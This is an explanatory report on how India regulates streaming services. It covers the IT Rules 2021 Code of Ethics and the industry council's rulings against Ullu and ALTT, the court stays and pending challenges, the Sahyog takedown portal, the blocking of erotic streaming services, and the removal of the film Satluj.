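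In June 2023 the council recommended punitive action for the first time, against its member Ullu, according to Business Standard. It later found against ALTT, another member. Both services specialised in erotic series, and the government has since blocked both.

The reasoning in the Ullu case became public, so outsiders could compare it with the Rules. The council reprimanded Ullu and "strongly" advised it to remove or modify the episodes. Srivastava (2023) argued in *Obscene Takedowns* that the council had exceeded its powers, because a Level II body cannot ask for removal and obscenity is not a ground on which it may refer a title to the ministry for deletion.

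The council's defenders could reply that its job is to enforce the Code, which forbids services to show anything the law prohibits. Srivastava accepted that the council may tell a service to drop a title that a court has already banned, but would leave it to the courts to decide whether a title is illegal. The council had only advised Ullu to act, but Business Standard reported that it had ordered Ullu to remove the content within fifteen days or face punishment. A service reading that coverage would have had little reason to treat the advice as optional.

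The Advertising Standards Council of India (ASCI), also an industry body, publishes much more about its results than the DPCGC does. Its *Half Yearly Complaints Report 2025-26* (2025) records 407 complaints from consumers, companies and consumer groups between April and September 2025, up from 306 in the same months of 2024. It also gives the share of advertisers that complied with ASCI's decisions (88%), the share of cases that advertisers did not contest (62%), and a breakdown of violations by medium. The difference in caseload between ASCI and the DPCGC means little, because there are far more advertisements than series and viewers can complain to ASCI directly.

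### Why so few appeals?

The industry says the system works. Staff at leading services told Storyboard18 in 2023 that companies had resolved 90% of complaints at Level I and that only one case, against a regional service, had gone to Level III. Storyboard18 also reported that police complaints, protests and vandalism against production companies had declined since the Rules took effect. The employees were not named, and they had a reason to praise the system because MIB had just proposed a body to review scripts before production and the services were trying to stop it.

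The 90% figure is plausible. In November 2023, three services in the DPCGC's network (Amazon Prime Video, Netflix and Amazon miniTV) closed twelve complaints under the Code. At that rate they would close 288 in two years, and the council's fifteen cases would be about 5% of that. This rough estimate from one month suggests that about 95% of Code complaints went no further than the service.

However, the three services agreed with only one of the twelve "resolved" complaints. Most of the other eleven ended because the service rejected them and the viewer did not appeal. Some viewers may have accepted the explanation, and many complaints may have been weak. One of the employees told Storyboard18 that 80 in every 100 complaints had no merit, but this was a company's judgement of complaints against itself.

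The claim about police complaints and vandalism is harder to assess, because Storyboard18 gave no numbers. A formal complaints channel could well have reduced both by giving angry viewers another place to complain. Entrackr suggested another explanation, that services were making fewer titles likely to cause religious or political offence. That would reduce both police complaints and appeals, but complaint statistics would not show the loss of such titles. One of Storyboard18's industry sources wondered whether *Jaane Bhi Do Yaaro*, a 1983 satire on corruption, could be made today.

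Critics think few viewers know the system exists. Aman Taneja, a lawyer at Ikigai Law, told Entrackr that low awareness might explain the council's small caseload. Taneja also pointed out that court orders had put parts of the Rules on hold, so it was unclear whether the councils had to operate at all. The ministry's figures support the point about awareness. In the year to March 2025, the government received more than a thousand complaints about streaming and had to pass many of them to the companies. People who knew how the system worked would have complained to the service first. However, Amazon's monthly total shows that its customers can find its complaints channel when they want it.

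The other criticism is that companies judge complaints against each other. The council may have dismissed all twelve complaints because it was biased or because they were weak, and it did not publish the details needed to tell which. It has ruled against a member, Ullu, but Ullu was a small service with no seat on the board, and its erotic series were an easy target. A published decision against Amazon or Netflix would be stronger evidence of independence.

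Even some streaming services do not know the rules. PhonePe, an Indian payments company, requires streaming services to join a Level II body before they can use its payment gateway. In October 2026 it signed an agreement with the DPCGC to help them join, because of "limited awareness" among the services, according to IANS's *PhonePe and DPCGC forge partnership to drive regulatory compliance* (2026). IAMAI's president, Subho Ray, welcomed the agreement as a way to extend self-regulation to more companies. PhonePe's requirement also creates a practical penalty for not joining, which the Rules lack, because a service that refuses cannot collect subscriptions through PhonePe. Services that earn money from advertising, or use a payment company with no such requirement, can still operate without joining.

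## The court challenges to the Code of Ethics

In August 2021, less than six months after the IT Rules took effect, the Bombay High Court suspended the rule that requires publishers to follow the Code of Ethics. More than five years later, no court appears to have decided whether that rule is valid. News organisations led the litigation because Part III put their reporting under the same three levels of regulation as streaming. The streaming services did not join, as far as published reports show, and kept following the Code.

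### What the Constitution and the IT Act allow

Article 19(1)(a) of the Constitution gives every citizen freedom of speech and expression. Article 19(2) allows the state to restrict that freedom by law, if the restriction is reasonable and falls under one of eight listed grounds. Four of them also appear in Section 69A: India's sovereignty and integrity, its security, its foreign relations, and public order. The other four are decency or morality, contempt of court, defamation, and incitement to any offence.

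The list is closed and includes neither taste nor accuracy, so the government cannot defend a restriction by arguing that it raises standards of either. The list does include decency and morality, so a law on sexual content in streaming series could pass this test.

The restriction must also come from a body with the power to make it. Parliament often lets a ministry fill in the details of an Act by making rules, known as delegated legislation. Rules that go beyond the Act are *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers"), and a court can strike them down. Section 87 of the IT Act lets the government make rules "to carry out the provisions of this Act" and then lists particular subjects. For the 2021 Rules, the government relied on two of them: the procedure for blocking content under Section 69A, and the guidelines that intermediaries must observe to keep their safe harbour. Neither mentions standards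 for publishers.

The government must lay its rules before both Houses of Parliament for thirty days of session, and the Houses can jointly change or cancel them. But the rules take effect without waiting for this, and a rule that exceeds the Act remains invalid even if Parliament does not object.

The two objections would leave Parliament with different options. If the Code fails only because the IT Act does not authorise it, Parliament could pass a new Act containing the same Code. But if the Code restricts speech for reasons outside Article 19(2), an ordinary Act would fail too.

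### The Bombay High Court's order

In 2021, the company that runs The Leaflet, a news and opinion website, and Nikhil Wagle, a veteran journalist and editor, separately petitioned the Bombay High Court. They asked it to suspend Rules 9, 14 and 16 until it could hear the case in full. Wagle also asked for a stay of Rule 7, which takes safe harbour away from intermediaries that break the Rules. Chief Justice Dipankar Datta and Justice G. S. Kulkarni ruled on these requests on 14 August in *Agij Promotion of Nineteenonea Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Union of India* (2021).

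The government's lawyer, Anil Singh, argued that courts should presume a rule valid until the final hearing. He saw no urgency, since the ministry had not yet formed the Inter-Departmental Committee or acted against either petitioner. He also argued that MeitY had the power to make Part III and delegate its administration to MIB, and told the court that 97% of some 1,800 digital publishers had not challenged the Rules. The presumption of validity is a serious argument because Indian courts seldom suspend legislation before a full hearing. The 97% figure is weak support for his case, since a small website may stay out of court because of the cost.

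The judges nevertheless suspended Rule 9(1), the duty to follow the Code, and Rule 9(3), which creates the three levels. They found, on a preliminary view, that Section 87 gave the government no power to make such a rule. They read the IT Act as allowing censorship of online content only through Section 69A.

The judges also objected to the way the Code turned other bodies' standards into binding law. Its section on news requires publishers to follow the Press Council of India's norms of journalistic conduct and the Programme Code for cable television. The Press Council can only warn, admonish or censure, and its norms depend on the conscience of journalists. Under Rule 14, a breach of the same norms could lead to an order to apologise or, in some cases, to delete an article. They thought that a writer who followed the Programme Code in full could not criticise anyone's conduct in public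 life.

A publisher could therefore stay within the limits on speech that Article 19(2) permits and still face sanctions under the Rules. The judges found the terms so broad that the committee could hold a writer to account for anything it wished, and they expected fear of this to deter writers from criticising public figures.

| Rule | What it does | The court's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
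| 9(1) | Obliges publishers to follow the Code | Suspended it | Outside the IT Act; likely to infringe free speech |
| 9(2) | Keeps publishers answerable under other laws | Left it in force | None given |
| 9(3) | Creates the three levels | Suspended it | As for 9(1) |
| 14 | Sets up the Inter-Departmental Committee | Postponed the question | The committee did not yet exist |
| 16 | Allows emergency blocking | Refused a stay | Same terms as a 2009 rule that the petitioners had never contested |
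| 7 | Removes safe harbour from intermediaries that break the Rules | Refused a stay | Wagle had not shown that he was an intermediary |

The petitioners could return to court over Rule 14 once the ministry had formed the committee. The court also refused the government's request to put its order on hold.

In discussing Rule 16, the judges mistakenly listed decency or morality among the grounds for an emergency block. Those words come from Article 19(2) and do not appear in Section 69A, which the judges had quoted in full earlier. A passing description in an interim order cannot add a ground to a statute, so indecency is still not a reason for blocking streaming content.

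The 2009 emergency rule on which Rule 16 was modelled is also being challenged in the Supreme Court. According to One Law Street's *IT Blocking Rules Challenge Before Supreme Court*, one petition asks the judges to strike the rule down or to require officials to notify the creator of the content, supply a copy of the interim order and hold a hearing before the final decision. If the petitioners succeed, the government will find it hard to defend Rule 16 as it stands.

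### How far the stay extends

A High Court is the highest court of one or more states, so the Bombay order's effect elsewhere was uncertain at first. On the day of the ruling, The News Minute's *Bombay HC stays provisions of IT Rules* noted that the relief might apply either to The Leaflet alone or to all digital media.

The Delhi High Court had taken a different approach that summer. The publishers of The Wire, The Quint and the fact-checking site Alt News asked for a stay after the government sent them a new notice to comply. A two-judge vacation bench declined, saying that the notice only implemented rules that no court had suspended, according to DT Next's *HC refuses to stay new IT rules regulating digital news media*. The judges offered to write a reasoned order, but the publishers preferred to try again before the regular bench in July, so the refusal decided little about whether the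 Rules were valid.

In September, the Madras High Court considered the Bombay order on petitions from the Digital News Publishers Association and the musician T. M. Krishna. News publishers complained that the government was still sending them notices under Rule 9 and argued that the Bombay stay should apply throughout India. The judges recorded in *Digital News Publishers Association v. Union of India* (2021) that the government's lawyer accepted this. They saw substance in the complaint that government oversight could deprive the media of its independence, but issued no separate stay of Rule 9 because the Bombay stay was already in place.

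Supreme Court Observer's *Madras High Court stays IT Rules* treated this as extending the stay nationwide. That may well be the effect, but it rests on the government's concession, not a ruling. The concession makes enforcing Rule 9 elsewhere awkward for the government, although another court could examine the question afresh.

### Does the stay free streaming services?

Both Bombay petitioners worked in news, and the judges quoted only the news section of the Code. But they mistakenly wrote as if Rule 9 also bound streaming services to the Press Council's norms and the Programme Code. The streaming section has its own standards on ratings, parental locks and sensitive subjects. The objection that the Code borrows standards from elsewhere therefore does not help a service like Netflix.

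The Section 87 objection does help streaming services, because if the IT Act gives no power to impose a code on publishers, it makes no difference whether they publish news or drama. The court also did not limit its stay of the two sub-rules to the petitioners or to news. Lawyers read the stay broadly at the time. Mondaq's *Bombay High Court Stays OTT Code of Ethics* put streaming in its title, and Nishith Desai Associates' *Bombay High Court imposes interim stay on provisions of new IT Rules* (2021) said the suspended duties applied to online news and entertainment platforms. Supreme Court Observer's *Transfer of IT Rules Challenges* also reported that the interim orders barred action against both kinds of platform.

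The stay therefore most probably covers streaming services, but the final judgment may treat them differently from news. The list of subjects in Section 87 is illustrative, since the Act introduces it as "without prejudice to the generality" of the wider power. The government could argue that age ratings and parental locks help carry out the Act's ban on publishing obscene material. Critics could reply that making obscenity a crime does not authorise a ministry to classify lawful drama. A court could accept the government's argument for streaming and still strike down the code for news, where the threat to political criticism is much greater.

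### Why the services went on complying

The ministry and the industry continued to act as though the three levels were in force. MIB registered the DPCGC four days after the Bombay order, registered the broadcasters' council in 2023, and kept sending advisories about the Code to services.

Compliance was a small burden for the services. Shreya and colleagues found in their interviews that most had the required ratings before 2021. Parents also find ratings useful whether or not the law requires them. A service that dropped its ratings and complaints officer would have had to restore them if a court lifted the stay.

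Defying the Code also carried risks that the stay did not remove. Publishers remain subject to criminal law, as the *Tandav* case showed. The ministry kept its emergency power under Rule 16, although whether Section 69A applies to publishers is disputed. If the industry rejected self-regulation, the ministry could also propose stricter rules, such as the compulsory certificates it began to consider in 2026.

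The foreign services had another reason to leave the litigation to others. Article 19(1)(a) protects citizens, so a foreign company cannot easily invoke it in its own name. It can still argue that a rule exceeds the IT Act, but a newspaper or journalist can make both arguments.

The duty to follow the Code has been suspended for most of the period since 2021, so the streaming services' good behaviour may reflect caution and commercial interest more than legal obligation. Companies with less to lose might have behaved differently under the same legally uncertain rule, which limits what can be concluded from the streaming record.

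### Waiting for a judgment

The government wanted one court to decide all the cases. In July 2021 it asked the Supreme Court to take them over, and in May 2022 the Supreme Court paused the High Court proceedings, according to ThePrint's *SC transfers pleas against IT Rules 2021 to Delhi HC*. The Bombay judges had set their final hearing for September 2021, but it produced no final judgment.

On 22 March 2024 the Supreme Court sent the petitions to the Delhi High Court, which already had many of them. One lawyer suggested Kerala instead, because the earliest petitions came from there, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Supreme Court transfers challenges to IT Rules 2021* (2024). The government's argument for a transfer was reasonable, since the same Rules apply across the country and conflicting judgments would leave publishers unsure what to do. But the transfer also meant starting again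 before judges who had not heard the earlier arguments.

The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, had counted 17 challenges by then. Several had little to do with publishers, such as WhatsApp and Facebook's objection that tracing the first sender of a message would break end-to-end encryption. In October 2024 the Delhi High Court agreed with the lawyers to hear the challenges to Part III first and those to Part II afterwards, according to SFLC.in's *Constitutional Challenges to the Information Technology*. Both sides had already filed their written arguments.

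The batch was still before the court in January 2026, when it took up 24 places on one day's list under the lead case, the Delhi High Court's *Foundation for Independent Journalism v. Union of India* (2021). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have given judgment on Part III or lifted the Bombay stay. Neither side has much reason to hurry, since news publishers have their protection from the Code and the ministry keeps its emergency power and the cooperation of the large streaming services.

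### The fact-check unit

Courts have moved faster on Part II, which covers intermediaries. In April 2023 the government amended the Rules so that it could appoint a fact-check unit to identify fake, false or misleading posts about its own work. A platform that left up a post the unit had flagged risked losing its safe harbour. The comedian Kunal Kamra and others challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court.

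The government argued that it knows the facts about its own work best, that false claims about public schemes can do damage, and that a user could still defend a post in court. The petitioners replied that the amendment let the government judge criticism of itself. In January 2024 the two judges disagreed with each other, so the case went to a third.

The third judge refused interim relief on 11 March, the government announced its unit on 20 March, and the Supreme Court put the announcement on hold the next day (Supreme Court of India, 2024). In September 2024 the third judge struck down the amendment because it exceeded the IT Act, was vague and restricted speech beyond what Article 19(2) allows. That article's closed list of grounds was central to the ruling because it does not include falsehood alone.

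The fact-check ruling is more directly relevant to AI-generated content than the stay of Rule 9. The February 2026 rules on such content apply to intermediaries, and Section 87 lets the government write guidelines for them, so the Bombay judges' main objection to Rule 9 would be harder to make against those rules. But the fact-check ruling shows that a rule for intermediaries can still fail if it is vague or restricts speech on grounds the Constitution doesn't list.

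### Takedown notices and the Sahyog portal

The largest current dispute concerns Section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act, under which an intermediary can lose its safe harbour if it leaves a post up after receiving a notice. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court narrowed the provision to unlawful acts that fall within Article 19(2), which still covers more grounds than Section 69A.

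Officials send many of these notices through Sahyog, a portal run by the home ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre. According to ThePrint, the government says the portal is meant to automate the notices and bring agencies and platforms together so that they can act against unlawful content immediately. Speed is a good reason for such a system when a post is a fraud or an image of child abuse, because the harm may be done within hours. Since February 2026, platforms have had only three hours to comply.

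Gupta's *X Corp vs Sahyog Portal* reports that X, formerly Twitter, counted 29,118 removal requests from government agencies in the first half of 2025. MeitY's blocking committee recommended blocking 6,268 Twitter addresses in 2021 and 2022, so the monthly rate in 2025 was more than eighteen times as high. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and X's total may include requests under other laws.

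X argues that Section 79(3)(b) only states when a platform loses its protection and does not empower officers to order removal. It says such orders must go through Section 69A and the safeguards of the 2009 blocking rules. Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge in September 2025, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. *Karnataka High Court Refuses To Issue Notice On DIGIPUB News Foundation's Plea* (James, 2026) reports that the judge treated Section 79(3)(b) as a separate source of power for officials to issue blocking orders through the Sahyog portal.

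The disagreement is about what happens when a platform refuses to comply with a notice. On X's reading, the platform can leave the post up and defend it in court if sued or prosecuted, so a notice is a warning about liability. For a company that handles thousands of notices a month, the difference may be mostly theoretical, because defending even a few posts costs far more than removing them all. Safeguards before removal therefore matter, such as the committee that considers requests under the ordinary Section 69A procedure.

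X appealed, and in March 2026 a two-judge bench asked the government to respond, according to Informist's *HC notice to govt on X plea against content blocking orders* (2026). DigiPub, an association of digital news publishers, also appealed. In Bombay, Kamra and the senior advocate Haresh Jagtiani had petitions pending against the portal.

In *Union of India v. DIGIPUB News India Foundation* (2026), the Supreme Court of India halted all four cases on 22 July 2026 while it considered a government request to hear them itself. The government had also asked for them to be joined with another of its matters already before the Court, according to The Tech Trace's *Edition 34*. The halt favours the government in practice, because Justice Nagaprasanna's ruling stands while the appeals wait and officials can keep using the portal. In the litigation over the Code, by contrast, publishers have an interim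 order in their favour, which the government is waiting to have removed.

The Supreme Court set the next date for 10 August. A month later the cases had still not resumed, and on 11 September the Bombay High Court adjourned the Kamra and Jagtiani petitions indefinitely, according to Benwal's *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (2026). In October the Supreme Court commented on Sahyog's potential to detect and remove child abuse material, according to Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026). The judges said they expected much more of the portal than it could yet do. Their comments suggest sympathy for one of its uses but do not resolve X's argument about whether the law permits the rest.

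Disputes over the notices have continued outside the four halted cases. In August X asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction that it join the portal, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). In November SFLC.in went to the Delhi High Court to challenge two notices, apparently from the Delhi Police, against its X account and some of its posts, according to webindia123's *Delhi HC to hear SFLC's plea challenging takedown notices* (2026).

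Two weeks later, on 19 November, the same court asked for responses to a petition from the legal news site LiveLaw. Instagram had restricted access in India to two of the site's short videos reporting on Supreme Court proceedings, and LiveLaw also objects to the automated blocking that the Rules require (LiveLaw, 2026). LiveLaw had earlier challenged the 2021 Rules as a news publisher. The Bombay stay protects its website from the Code of Ethics, but on Instagram LiveLaw is a user, and whether its videos stay available depends on how the platform responds to Part II.

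## The blocking of fifty streaming services, 2024 to 2026

Between March 2024 and February 2026 the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (MIB) cut off access to dozens of small streaming services that sold erotic series. It seems to have relied mainly on notices to intermediaries under Section 79, the power that X is contesting in court, rather than on the three levels. Two of the services, ALTT and Ullu, had belonged to the DPCGC since its registration in 2021, and the council had ruled against both before the ministry acted.

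### Three orders and a total of fifty

| Date | Services | What else the order covered | Services blocked before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2024 | 18 | 19 websites, 10 apps, 57 social media accounts | None |
| 23 July 2025 | 25 | 26 websites, 14 apps | 5 |
| 24 February 2026 | 5 | Not reported | Possibly 1 |

*India govt bans 18 OTTs and other platforms over pornographic content* (2024) lists the first 18 services blocked. Few Netflix viewers would know any of them. JURIST's *India government blocks streaming platforms over alleged obscenity* (2024) quotes an MIB statement objecting to nudity and to sexual acts between teachers and students or within families. The 2025 order was the largest and included the two best-known services, ALTT and Ullu. The 2026 order covered MoodXVIP, Koyal Playpro, Digi Movieplex, Feel and Jugnu, according to NewKerala's *Govt Blocks 5 OTT Platforms for Obscene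 Content, Cites Legal Violations* (2026).

On 22 July 2026, the ministers Ashwini Vaishnaw and L. Murugan told the Lok Sabha in separate written replies that the government had disabled 50 streaming services in the past two years. ProKerala's *50 OTT platforms blocked in last 2 years for obscene content* (2026) covers Vaishnaw's reply, and Srinivas's *50 OTT Platforms Disabled in 2 Years for Displaying Obscene Content* (2026) covers Murugan's. Neither report gives a breakdown of the 50.

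The three orders add up to 48 services, not 50. The period doesn't fit either, because counting back two years from July 2026 would leave out the first order and reduce the total to 30. The ministers may have used "two years" loosely and included two services that MIB blocked without publicity. Or they may have counted websites, since the first two orders covered 19 and 26, and one for each of the last five services brings the total to 50, though that could be a coincidence.

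The three orders covered only 43 different services, because five names from 2024 (Triflicks, NeonX VIP, MoodX, Mojflix and Fugi) appear again in the 2025 order. The count is 42 if MoodXVIP is MoodX under a longer name.

### What the council did about ALTT and Ullu

ALTT, formerly ALTBalaji, came from the group of Balaji Telefilms, a large television producer. Vibhu Agarwal, who had worked in the steel industry, launched Ullu in 2018. It had more than 110 million downloads by 2025, according to *Inside India's Soft Porn Streaming Industry* (Parasuraman, 2025). Ullu released about four series a month, each costing 1.5 to 2 million rupees to make, and charged 90 rupees for ten days of access. In the year to March 2024 it took in nearly 930 million rupees and made a net profit of more than 150 million.

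The council's June 2023 order against Ullu, which Srivastava criticised as beyond its powers, concerned four series. Ullu's lawyer argued that the service offered drama, horror, thrillers and comedy to viewers over eighteen and had safeguards to keep minors out. The council found that Ullu's "solitary aim" was to show sexual content, The Hindu reported. In December 2023 the council's chair, Arjan Kumar Sikri, advised all members, without naming Ullu, to make sure their titles complied with the laws on obscenity and pornography.

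The council then directed Ullu to remove more than 100 series, government sources said in The Northlines' *25 OTT platforms banned for streaming obscene content* (2025). The sources said the council had found that Ullu would take down or edit a series temporarily, then restore the unedited version. The council also had ALTT edit scenes that it considered "totally distasteful and bizarre", with sex and nudity that the story did not justify.

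The unnamed officials who gave this account were defending the block, and they gave no dates or titles. By March 2024 the council had published only one of its orders, from June 2023, so outsiders cannot check how often series returned or what had changed in them. Still, the accusation is specific, and the officials attributed it to a council whose retired judge could have contradicted them.

If the account is right, Ullu had found a weak point in the Rules. *Section 12(7) in Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)* (Indian Kanoon, 2021) requires the council to refer a service to Level III when it fails to comply "within the time specified". A service that removes a series on time and restores it months later has arguably met the deadline. The council could have treated restoring the series as a fresh breach, but the reports of the block do not mention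 that it referred Ullu to the ministry.

The council's lawful sanctions were also poorly suited to the problem. Its most useful power over an ordinary service is to raise a title's age rating, but Ullu already said that it served only adults, and there is no rating above A. A warning card would only have told Ullu's subscribers what they already knew about the content.

Permanently removing series was expensive. By Parasuraman's figures, 100 series would have cost 150 to 200 million rupees to make, at least as much as Ullu's reported profit for a year. Older series had probably earned back much of that, but they still gave subscribers a reason to pay. Uploading removed series again cost almost nothing because the council could not impose a fine.

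### The child-rights commission, Google and *House Arrest*

The most effective pressure on Ullu before the block came from outside the three levels. The National Commission for Protection of Child Rights (NCPCR), a statutory body, sent notices about the service to MIB, Google and Apple. Google replied that it had found no inappropriate content featuring children, so the commission was apparently worried that children could watch the service. But Google found sexual content that broke its rules for apps. After a notice from Google, much of Ullu's usual material disappeared from the Android version, The Hindu reported in March 2024.

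Google could stop distributing the app, a serious threat to a service people watch on their phones, and the council had no comparable power.

The effect does not seem to have lasted. The NCPCR complained about Ullu and ALTT in July and August 2024, and in September MIB wrote to all 25 services it would later block, asking them to stop publishing obscene material. MIB issued its general advisory on the Code and the obscenity laws in February 2025.

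In May 2025 a clip from Ullu's reality show *House Arrest* spread on social media. The host asked contestants to act out sex positions, and one challenge required women to remove their underwear from under their clothes on camera. The National Commission for Women summoned the host and Agarwal over what it called a violation of consent, according to Inc42's *Ullu Takes Down 'Explicit' Show House Arrest, NCW Summons CEO*. Ullu withdrew the show after MIB intervened.

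This complaint was about how the programme treated the women who appeared in it, so an age rating could not have addressed it. The case also showed that MIB could get a single title removed from Ullu by pressing for it. Less than three months later, the ministry blocked the entire service.

### Which power the ministry used

Reports differ on the legal basis for the blocks. Outlook Business' *India Blocks 25 OTT Platforms for Streaming Obscene Content Under IT Act* attributed the July 2025 block to Section 69A. Sharma (2025), in *25 OTT sites blocked over obscene content*, named Section 79(3)(b), and Storyboard18 added that MIB had invoked Rule 3(1)(d), a rule for intermediaries in Part II. Section 79(3)(b) is more likely, because Vaishnaw cited it in his reply to Parliament and obscenity is not a ground for blocking under Section 69A. The Logical Indian's *Government Blocks 5 OTT Platforms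 in Fresh Crackdown* (2026) also attributed the February 2026 block to Section 69A, but wrongly listed decency among that section's grounds.

Rule 15 confines ordinary blocking orders to specific items, so MIB could hardly have used it to block all of Ullu. Section 79 notices go to internet providers and app stores, which have little reason to risk their safe harbour for another company's erotic series.

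Before the July 2025 order, MIB consulted four ministries (home affairs, women and children, electronics, and law), the business federations FICCI and CII, and experts on women's and children's rights, according to The Week's *ALTT ULLU among 25 OTT apps banned for obscene vulgar content* (2025). The four ministries also have seats on the Inter-Departmental Committee, but none of the reports describes a Committee hearing at which the services could reply.

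If X's legal argument about Section 79(3)(b) is right, MIB had no power to order the blocks, and the providers were free to refuse at their own risk. The Karnataka ruling against X supports MIB for now.

### Services outside the councils, and services that came back

Only two of the 43 blocked services, ALTT and Ullu, were among the DPCGC's 14 members when the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting registered it. The council had grown to about 40 members by 2025, and a few of the other blocked services may have joined, but press reports on the blocks identify only these two as members. Most of the blocked services therefore probably had no Level II body, although they were required to join one.

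The blocks are therefore weak evidence about whether self-regulation works for the companies that take part in it. Only the cases of ALTT and Ullu bear directly on that question, and two cases are a small sample.

Five of the 18 services blocked in March 2024 were publishing again on new web addresses by July 2025, and MIB had to block them again. *Crackdown on OTT platforms* (Nagar, 2025) reports that a parliamentary committee found services had evaded the blocks by changing their names and IP addresses and by using AI to hide who they were. The committee wanted tougher punishment for repeat offenders.

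Ullu, by contrast, had a known founder, published accounts and, since February 2024, an application to sell shares to the public. It was easy to find and had a good deal to lose, so a penalty short of closure might have worked, though it would do little against an operator who can register a new web address within a day.

### The missing step between a warning and a block

For obscene content, the Rules provide nothing between a reprimand and a block. Even if the council had referred Ullu to Level III, the Inter-Departmental Committee could have issued another warning or asked for another disclaimer, but could not have recommended deleting a series for obscenity. ThePrint reported that MIB told the same parliamentary committee there was a "regulatory gap" in dealing with online media and streaming, and that the ministry was working on the matter.

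A fine is the obvious option, but it would have to exceed what a series cost to make, since a company in Ullu's position could treat anything smaller as a production expense. Another option is an order to remove a title and keep it off the service, with monthly checks by the council, which would have dealt directly with the re-uploading.

Both would give more power to a body that already worries free-speech critics. Srivastava feared that the industry councils would follow the CBFC, which is supposed to certify films but came to demand cuts for reasons of taste and politics. A council that could fine its members would need to publish its reasons and accept appeals to a court.

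The state can already prosecute streaming services. MIB accused the services of publishing obscene and sexually explicit material, a crime under Sections 67 and 67A of the IT Act, and of breaking the penal code and a 1986 law on the indecent representation of women. In a trial, a judge would have to watch a particular series and decide whether it broke the law. But trials are slow, and the series could stay online in the meantime.

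### Arguments over the blocks

The government's case rests on the warnings MIB sent to all 25 services ten months before blocking them, which officials said the services ignored. Officials also said their series had long explicit scenes and hardly any storyline or social message. This matters legally because the IT Act exempts sexual material that serves art, literature or learning.

The parliamentarian Priyanka Chaturvedi, who had publicised the *House Arrest* clip, welcomed the July 2025 order, and Anup Chandrasekharan, an executive at the media company IN10, called it "cultural correction", ContentAsia reported. Sonam Chandwani, a lawyer, told Nagar that the services would struggle to overturn the order unless they could prove a procedural lapse.

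Nivedita Basu, a former Ullu vice-president, disputed the description of the series, telling Parasuraman that a typical 100-minute series had 20 to 25 minutes of erotic scenes and would still work as a story without them. Ullu also avoided graphic nudity, according to The Hindu, which thought this had helped keep it off the 2024 list. Section 67 covers material that is lascivious or tends to "deprave and corrupt", and reasonable people could disagree about whether a series fits those words. Section 67A, on sexually explicit acts, is more specific, but The Northlines reported that only some of the services had broken it.

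Siddharth Chandrashekhar, an advocate at the Bombay High Court, objected to the scale of the order. He told Nagar that courts might ask whether blocking a whole service, which also removes its lawful titles, fitted the violation. This is the critics' best argument, particularly for ALTT, because the reported findings against it concerned some scenes the council had told it to edit. The argument is weaker for Ullu if the company did restore series it had agreed to remove.

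Critics also object to secrecy. SFLC.in counted 55,607 websites, posts, accounts and other items blocked between 2015 and March 2022, and said that officials often cited confidentiality when asked why. The July 2025 order was less obscure than most because its contents reached the press. The communications consultant Sourya Banerjee told Nagar that it was very detailed and listed the earlier action against the services. But subscribers still cannot look up which episodes MIB considered criminal.

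The Congress politician Rajeev Shukla accepted that the government should stop obscene content, but accused it of using such bans against websites and YouTube channels that oppose it (Lokmat Times, 2025). The reports on the 25 services give no sign that the services were chosen for political reasons. Shukla's concern applies less to these bans than to the power behind them, since an official can send the same kind of notice about a news video.

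Banerjee defended the order's legality but doubted that it would achieve much. Ullu had about 2.7 million paying subscribers, many of them in smaller cities, and Banerjee expected them to move to unregulated sites. Such sites have no council to hear complaints and may not check users' ages.

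## The removal of the film Satluj in July 2026

The three blocking orders of 2024 to 2026 applied to small services that sold erotic series. In July 2026 the government instructed ZEE5, a large service that belongs to the broadcasters' council, to remove a single film, *Satluj*. ZEE5 had released the film on 3 July and took it down two days later. The government's reason was national security, which, unlike obscenity, is a ground for blocking under Section 69A.

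### Four years at the film board

*Satluj* is about Jaswant Singh Khalra, a human rights activist who gathered evidence of the illegal mass cremation of thousands of people in Punjab during the armed insurgency of the 1980s and 1990s. Khalra alleged that many of them had disappeared after the police took them into custody. He himself disappeared in 1995. In 2005 a court convicted four Punjab Police personnel of abducting and murdering him, and in 2007 the High Court raised their sentences to life imprisonment, according to ThePrint's *Centre to refer ‘Satluj’ to inter-departmental committee under IT Rules after takedown* (2026).

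The director, Honey Trehan, completed the film in 2022, with the Punjabi singer and actor Diljit Dosanjh as Khalra, and the makers applied for a cinema certificate. The CBFC first asked for 21 cuts and a new title. A second committee raised the number of cuts to 85, and the total eventually reached 127, according to Tripathi's *Everything Flows, Except Satluj…Through Your ZEE5 App*, an article on the intellectual property blog SpicyIP. The makers changed the original title, *Ghallughara*, a Punjabi word associated with historic massacres of Sikhs, to *Punjab '95*.

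Trehan says the board wanted to remove references to Khalra, to Punjab and to the former prime minister Indira Gandhi, and to change scenes of police brutality. The makers challenged the demands in the Bombay High Court, then withdrew the case and accepted some of the changes, but the board's list kept growing, according to The News Minute's *Why Diljit Dosanjh's Satluj was removed from OTT two days after release*. The makers also pulled the film from the Toronto festival in 2023 without explaining why.

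### From release to ban

ZEE5 had bought the streaming rights after the cinema release stalled. On Friday 3 July it released the film uncut under a third title, *Satluj*, with no publicity. Dosanjh said the team had feared that publicity would stop the release.

ZEE5 removed the film in India on the evening of Sunday 5 July, while some viewers were watching it. The News Minute reports that ZEE5 had at first refused to remove the film without a formal communication from the government, and complied when one arrived that day. ZEE5 told viewers that the film would be unavailable "until further notice" because of "current developments". It also defended the film and promised to try to bring it back through "due process".

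On Monday unnamed officials told the news agency PTI that the government had directed the removal because of "security concerns". On Tuesday 7 July government sources said the film would go to the Inter-Departmental Committee.

On 8 July Ravneet Singh Bittu, the junior railways minister, denied that the central government had played any part in the film's removal and said that platforms make such decisions themselves, according to Prokerala's *No role in removal of 'Satluj' from OTT platform* (2026). Bittu does not work in the ministry that oversees streaming, and the Committee's later decision makes his denial very hard to believe.

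ZEE5 removed the film worldwide on the evening of 10 July, sources told NDTV (*Satluj Controversy*, 2026). It is unclear why the removal extended beyond India. The officials had spoken only of removing the film from the Indian service, and a security concern about Punjab does not obviously require removing it in countries such as Canada.

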